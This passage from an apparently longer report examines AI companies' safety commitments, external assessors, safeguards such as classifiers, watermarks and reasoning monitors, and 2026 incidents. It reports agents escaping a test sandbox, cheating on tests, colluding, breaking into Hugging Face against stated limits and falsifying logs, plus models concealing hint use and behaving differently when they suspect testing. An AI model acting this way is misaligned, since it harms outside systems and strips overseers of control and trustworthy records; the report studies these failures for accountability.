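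On 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what the company removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

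Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits to the assessor. The first two exclusions are easy to justify, but excluding model design could matter more because how a model is built may affect how dangerous it is. Anthropic also chose its own assessor, so a critic could say it picked an organisation it already knew.

METR is also the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest. SecureBio reviews one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

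On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept most of its promise, and did so quickly. It is still unclear whether the terms will hold when METR finds something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had been reviewing the company's reports since 2025, so these reviews do not show how much the new access adds.

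### What OpenAI promised and what it granted

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
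- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, including failures that the company's own tests missed. A second assessment, of how well OpenAI monitors its models, was still under discussion.
- **Transluce** will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that in 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses test results to decide whether to release a model.
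- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI will give the assessors far more access than it had allowed before. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The assessors will also see unreleased models and training records, so they may be able to find problems long before OpenAI releases a model.

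But the terms fall short of what an employee would normally have. The agreement with Apollo is the best documented, and it differs from METR's arrangement at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | What Apollo needs to examine agreed claims, for agreed models and periods |
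| Conversations | Company encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model design | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No company veto; METR can dispute removals | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it shows |

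The assessors acknowledge these limits. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs the same access an employee has, because a developer might otherwise hide unfavourable information. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo still called its project an ambitious first step towards wider access.

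Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it, but it can report that the company refused to do so. These terms do not force OpenAI to reveal a problem, but they make it harder for the company to hide that information has been left out.

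METR also got less than it asked for. In October it had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to a company's code and systems as employees who study similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work would be "less expansive" than that proposal. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, drew attention to the footnote.

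Other researchers were more critical. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors who see only the records they ask for may never hear of a problem that staff discuss every day.

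OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, described the access as deep and said it included some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

That is a fair defence of the agreements as a start, but it does not address the complaint that Altman promised something else. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He praises the choice of assessors and is glad the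 work is happening at all, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger promise.

It is too early to say that Altman has broken his promise, because he had not given a date and OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase. He will have kept it, though late, if later phases give at least one assessor the kind of broad access to staff and systems that Anthropic gave. But if OpenAI decides that the current terms fulfil the promise, it will have done less than he promised.

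### The dismissed safety researchers

The agreements came weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that managers told him, without giving details, that he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

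Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

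OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing the three researchers for raising concerns and said it never dismissed anyone for that reason. In the same statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising the contracts.

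Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the company held against them. They may also have broken a real rule that was too strict for people whose job was to inform outsiders.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but five weeks later METR was among the four assessors. However, he now thinks that Altman's offer of employee-like access was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

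The dismissals could make the assessments less useful, whatever the reason for them. An assessor learns most from employees who volunteer things the assessor did not know to ask about. If staff think Korbak was dismissed for talking too freely to METR, they may say little even to assessors OpenAI has approved. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, which is a much clearer signal, though no serious disagreement has yet tested that instruction either.

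### Promises kept, missed, rewritten and impossible to check

The main commitments can be sorted by what became of them and by what they would have cost:

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House, 2023) | Very low | Kept by all 16 companies |
| Accept reports of flaws (White House, 2023) | Low | Kept by some, missed by others in early 2024 |
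| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | High | Impossible to check for most companies |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Low | Kept by at least eight at about the deadline; missed by Z.ai |
| 20% of computing power for alignment (OpenAI, 2023) | High | Missed at first, on Leike's account; later version impossible to check |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | Very high | Rewritten before any known test |
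| Admit embedded assessors (Anthropic, 2026) | Moderate | Mostly kept |
| Give assessors employee-like access (OpenAI, 2026) | Moderate | Partly kept; no deadline |

There is no clear record of companies keeping any of the demanding promises. They may have kept some in private, particularly those on protecting model weights, where secrecy is reasonable. But if companies often kept demanding promises, we would expect at least a few companies to have shown it, since they gain from a reputation for keeping their word.

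Anthropic's assessors are the best evidence that AI companies keep their safety commitments. The company accepted a real loss of control that no law required, and gave up much of the power over publication that it had first sought. It also had reasons to want the promise kept, because its chief executive was asking rivals and governments to accept the same inspection and would have struggled to do so if Anthropic had refused it. Accepting assessors was also a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so this case does not show whether Anthropic would stop training a model while its rivals continued.

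Difficulty does not explain every broken promise. Some companies failed to keep their promise to accept reports of flaws, although doing so would have taken little effort, and Z.ai still had no published framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. For promises like these, it might be enough to make a named person responsible and publish a list of companies that are late. Those measures would do little to secure a promise to pause, because a company that expects to lose its lead by pausing has a strong reason to rewrite the promise first, and its own framework usually lets it do so without anyone else's consent.

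## Which safety techniques AI developers use, and at what cost

The techniques a developer pays to run are better evidence of its priorities than its promises are. If the incentive and competition views are right, developers use whatever is cheap or improves the product, and won't use an expensive technique with no commercial benefit, however great the danger. The companies' safety frameworks are instead based on the principle that protection should increase with the danger. If developers follow that principle, their most thorough safeguards should be against the worst dangers, even when those safeguards are expensive.

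Five techniques allow a rough test, because they differ in price, in their appeal to customers and in the dangers they address.

### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A classifier is a separate model that checks the messages between a user and an AI system and blocks any that look dangerous. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request, and another scored the answer as the AI system wrote it and could stop it before it was finished.

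The main target is the universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer almost any question in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help them much less.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that adding classifiers to a model raised the share of jailbreak attempts it refused from 14% to more than 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

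The researchers considered these costs compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the same costs had limited deployment. Its new design uses less computation. It starts with a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. It needs little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

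Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computing power used and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues found that a later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop seems to have come before the new design.

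The evidence that the new system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to defeat. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in about 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in about 198,000. If the two systems were equally weak, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one in the new system.

Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the cheaper version existed. Sharma and colleagues say they did their research as part of the company's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Probably few customers were asking for a stricter filter on questions about weapons, so Anthropic was more likely worried about the danger, or about the scandal if somebody used Claude to build a weapon, than trying to increase sales.

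OpenAI runs a comparable system, in which a fast model picks out conversations about biology and a more expensive model examines them. xAI has also said it filters requests about biological and chemical weapons. The largest gap is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard for its open models, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out.

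### Watermarks on generated media

A watermark lets software recognise AI-generated text, images or sound. For images, a developer can hide a pattern in the pixels or attach a signed note to the file. The note is simpler, but it is lost if somebody takes a screenshot or a social media site removes it.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They made at least two images with each and found machine-readable marks in images from 19 systems (38%), though five of these marked only some of their images.

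Most of the systems that did not mark their images came from companies that had not built the underlying model. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Developers that marked images made in their own apps did not always mark images that other companies made through paid access to the same model.

Visible labels were even rarer, with nine systems adding one. Five of those nine let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many customers want images that do not look artificial, which gives companies a reason to charge for unlabelled ones.

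The large developers have since done more. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and released a public tool for detecting it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple and NVIDIA among Google's other partners.

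Watermarking text took longer. When a model writes, it often has several equally good choices for the next word. Google's text version of SynthID draws several candidates and gives each a number calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. It then chooses one through a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers. Readers don't notice the watermark, but a detector with the key can check whether words with high numbers appear more often than expected by chance.

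Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but decided not to release it, partly because a company survey had found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the service less if it marked their text, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. OpenAI also worried about people who write in a second language and rely more on AI for help, and about false accusations. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would accuse the writers of 10,000 out of every million human-written essays.

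OpenAI and Anthropic both began watermarking AI-generated text after European law required it. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the rules applied from 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on sale and fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the law as the reason for its watermark. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. In October, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union only. For businesses that build on OpenAI's models, the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on.

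By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several that predate the law. Six of the 19 may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings.

Watermarking has little effect on a model's output. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of Google's method on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers the model uses to choose words. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. Detection on code was hardly better than guessing, because code leaves the model few free choices. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude, because the company has not released matching answers with and without the watermark.

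The commercial cost may be larger. After Anthropic's announcement, the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues say much of the distrust arose because nobody could check the company's claims.

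Two leading developers did not use the technique on text for nearly two years after Google published its method, even though it used almost no extra computing power. The danger it addresses is real but far smaller than that of a biological weapon, so the delay is also consistent with developers putting the worst dangers first.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring on a model that was learning to write code. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of one type of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

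Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning without behaving any better. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning they monitor.

OpenAI had adopted a similar rule when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it would not train the model's reasoning to follow company policy or please users. It also hid the full reasoning from the public, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding the reasoning made the rule easier to keep, because customers would not see anything offensive or embarrassing in it. OpenAI later used a monitor to compare its models, and reported signs of deception in 4.8% of answers from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5.

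The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which shows users its model's reasoning, used rewards to shape that reasoning. Its 2025 paper on the R1 model describes a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. When DeepSeek trained the model to be harmless, it judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. Both decisions make sense for text that customers will read, but they may make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

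In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse. A technical error had given the code that scored the model access to its reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much it had changed the models' reasoning. The internal view explains this lapse better than the competition view does, because Anthropic had little to gain from breaking the rule, yet several models went through training before the company corrected the error.

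Developers continue to work on monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. But even careful monitoring has limits. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given hints to the answers of test questions. When it used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

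The monitor needs some computing power, and keeping reasoning easy to monitor may need more. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power to do the same work, and the researchers called this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". A developer that chose the smaller model because it is easier to monitor would give much stronger evidence of commitment than one that only monitors the reasoning its models already produce.

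### Looking inside a model before release

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its words. Their work might reveal a hidden aim in a model that passes every behavioural test.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams, so interpretability does not account for all of their success.

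Anthropic first used methods that examine and alter a model's internal activity in its pre-release checks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often. The ordinary tests had therefore made it look a little safer than it was. This is a mild case of means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a practice but the practice does not fully achieve its purpose.

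Such checks need scarce specialists, who must repeat much of the work for each new model. Customers see no benefit, and it is hard to set a rule for when the results should stop a release. Anthropic treated its findings on Sonnet 4.5 as one part of the evidence and did not decide in advance what result would block the launch. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is about training, not checks before release.

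Simple probes are the cheapest part of this research and the most widely adopted. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they detected harmful requests better than a more elaborate method it had been developing, and it moved effort away from that method. Anthropic's classifiers now use such probes for the first round of checking. The probes were adopted because they greatly reduced the cost of an existing safeguard. A method that could only warn of a model's hidden aim would not offer that saving.

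### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Testers often use a version without its normal safeguards, because they want to know what the model can do if the safeguards fail.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their leading models for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Such testing is less common at other companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only these three of the seven companies it graded reported substantial testing of this kind. A company that reports nothing may still test privately, though it would have little reason to hide reassuring results.

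The main burden on developers is time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That is plausible, but automated tests can find only the kinds of problem they are designed to detect.

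Developers can also launch a model before publishing its safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, but the public could already use it.

Developers admit that many tests are weak. Kumari describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 which warns that a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several more messages. In its example, a user seeking help with a romance scam gradually reframes the request as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Tests that count refusals can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a model that refuses every question about suicide will score well but may fail to help someone who needs it. These examples are about ordinary misuse, but the same weakness would affect a test of whether a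 model helps with weapons.

Checks before internal use are newer and less complete than checks before release, although a model can do harm before customers use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for the highest level of danger, and before release for the level below. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes 24 hours of alignment tests on an early version before the company allowed wide internal use.

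A day is much shorter than the months that testers once had for GPT-4. But it still delays a company that wants its engineers to have the best model immediately, and no customer would have noticed if Anthropic had skipped it.

### How large the alignment tax is

Researchers have tried to measure the alignment tax since at least 2021, when Askell and her colleagues tested their safety prompt. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

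RLHF used little computing power. OpenAI had spent 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, on GPT-3's original training, and the two main stages of RLHF added about 65, or 1.8%. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On balance, RLHF benefited most users, even though some test scores fell.

Later studies found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes work by Lin and colleagues, who tried several ways to reduce them. Merging the versions of a model from before and after RLHF worked best, though a slight loss remained.

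The trade-off between safety and ability has returned in models that reason at length. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that subsequent safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. Of the two sets of safety examples the paper compared, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities.

*SAVeR²* (2026), from November, defines this tax in a way that makes it easy to calculate. If a model's reasoning score is B before safety training and A afterwards, then

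tax = B − A if A is lower than B, and zero otherwise

For example, if a model solves 80% of a set of problems before safety training and 77% afterwards, the tax is three percentage points. If it solves 81% afterwards, there is no tax. The measured tax depends heavily on which problems are in the test.

Researchers are looking for ways to reduce the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several. Safety examples with shorter reasoning seem to do less damage, and one method does not change the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* aims to make the model safer without weakening it by selecting examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check.

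These results may not apply directly to frontier developers. Academic researchers usually add safety training to a finished open-weight model, while a large company can combine it with the rest of the training and adjust both. Outsiders usually cannot measure how much performance safety training removes from a company's model, because the company rarely releases the version without it. The academic figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating the performance loss in OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

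The cost of a safety technique can fall when somebody works on reducing it, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. However, somebody has to fund that work while the technique is still expensive. Anthropic had a commercial reason to fund it only because it had already decided to run the classifiers.

### How much effort goes to safety

The public figures on safety research effort are rough, and most are more than a year old. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 were on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues put the share at 1% to 3%. They called on large developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

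The number of people working on AI safety is also small. In September 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. His figures cover universities and non-profits as well as companies, and they depend on who counts as a safety researcher. For example, people might disagree about whether to include an engineer who makes a chatbot refuse to write insults.

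The shares of staff and computing power that companies devote to safety are harder to find and can change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. The best-known figure for computing power is still the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, a promise it apparently did not keep while the team existed.

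Which safety topics companies study may be more informative than how much safety research they do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Much of the work was on improving human feedback and on interpretability. Few or none of the papers covered how groups of AI agents might fail together, or systems that are safe by design. The researchers thought companies had little commercial reason to pursue these subjects. The companies may have done unpublished work, and they have widened their research since. Still, the pattern is roughly what we would expect if commercial benefit influenced which topics they chose.

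Spending a low share of its budget on safety does not prove that a developer neglects it. A small team can build a classifier that protects millions of conversations, and another company could spend a third of its budget on safety research that never reaches a product.

### Cost, benefit and use compared

| Technique | Cost to the developer | Commercial benefit | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
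| Classifiers for dangerous requests | About 24% more computing power in 2025, about 1% in 2026; some wrongly refused requests | Small, mainly avoiding scandal | Anthropic, OpenAI and some others, mostly against weapons; optional on open-weight models |
| Watermarks on images | Low | Small, and negative for some customers | Most large developers; 11 of 40 other image generators in 2025 |
| Watermarks on text | Little or no loss of quality on prose, up to three points on code | Negative, since some users object | Google since 2024; Anthropic and OpenAI after the European law |
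| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Some computing power, and limits on how the developer trains | Moderate, since it also finds faults in training | OpenAI and Anthropic, with a lapse at Anthropic; DeepSeek trained on the reasoning |
| Interpretability checks before release | Specialists' time | Little, apart from cheap probes | Mainly Anthropic |
| Capability tests before release | Staff time and possible delay | Little | Three leading developers; less evidence elsewhere |
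| Tests before internal use | Delay to the developer's own work | None, or negative | Recent and limited |

Commercial benefit and the size of the danger each explain only part of this pattern. Anthropic ran expensive classifiers before it had cheaper ones, and three developers test for dangerous capabilities that few customers ask about. The danger, or the fear of a scandal, seems to have motivated them. But they are also the richest and most closely watched developers. Cost and commercial benefit predict use much better among smaller companies and for techniques that annoy customers.

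The evidence is thin, because the table has only seven rows and most of the information about them comes from the developers. It gives little support to the idea that techniques spread just because they are cheap or easy to use. Text watermarks were cheap to run, but OpenAI held back its own while customers disliked the idea. Anthropic accidentally broke the rule against training on reasoning, although the rule was easy to follow.

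The two explanations differ most clearly on testing models before internal use. These tests are among the newest and least developed, as the commercial explanation predicts. If developers chose safety techniques according to danger, the tests would be among the most thorough, because a model that could sabotage its developer's research or escape its control might do so before release.

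## What AI companies changed after the 2026 break-ins by their agents

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident, and AI companies might also change after a visible failure. An accident could persuade a company to apply its existing safeguards more widely. Sceptics expect the company to fix the particular fault, wait for attention to fade and return to its old pace. The break-ins of 2026 are a good test because the developers already gave their customers protections that the developers did not use in their own research.

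Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face without being told to. They had got out of a closed test environment and were looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on an investigation at OpenAI's offices, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. Agents from Google and Meta also entered outside systems.

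### The safeguards missing from the tests

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several protections for the models it sells. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. A system prompt, meaning standing instructions given before a task, tells the model to stay within bounds. Customers can also have a second model review risky actions before they run. The agents in the July tests had none of these protections.

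Switching off the classifiers is normal in a test of dangerous capabilities, but a monitor that only watches can stay on, because watching an agent does not change how capable it is. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on its internal coding agents, but not on every training run and test in which a model used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Eight days later, in the technical report, it said the monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research. On either account, OpenAI did not use this monitoring on the hacking tests.

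OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. The monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and the cost may help explain why OpenAI had monitored only some of its models.

The missing instructions would have cost almost nothing to add, so cost cannot explain their absence. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists explicit boundaries in the prompt among the layers of defence that the company had needed and lacked. The internal view therefore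 explains better than the competition view why two leading developers both left out this safeguard.

Instructions alone might not have stopped these agents, though. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were told to use only one specified route to a solution and went to enormous trouble to get round this rule. Agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway.

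The test was faulty. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Removing the impossible tasks would have been dull work with no commercial reward, but it would have given the agents much less reason to look for a way out.

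The two reports seem to disagree about whether agents tampered with the logs that monitoring relies on. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to falsify their records affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different records. The falsified entries were small trials that were easy to spot, so a monitor would probably have noticed agents preparing them, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering.

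Most of what outsiders know about the missing safeguards comes from OpenAI. The investigators' agreement with the company covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would be adequate, and it let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published report.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

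- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **On 27 June**, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **On 5 July**, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired the faults they had found and reported one to the software's developer.
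- **On 7 July**, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders who handle incidents did not know how significant the message board was. The 27 June decision looks like an early stage of the normalisation of deviance, although NASA took years to get used to its damaged seals and OpenAI had only weeks.

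The July repairs also show that a company may make only limited repairs after a failure that nobody outside has seen. OpenAI spent two days closing the routes it knew about, then resumed the same test. The agents found another route. OpenAI made much larger changes only after the damage reached another company, which made the attack public.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI began shutting down the hacking test on 19 July. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the research model that drove most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

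On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because the model might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety framework. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so OpenAI was keeping an existing commitment even though this delayed its model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily.

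OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and to all tool use by Astra. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the run. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. In July, eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

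The system still relies partly on written reasoning, which can mislead a monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make misleading reasoning less likely, according to Fortune (2026).

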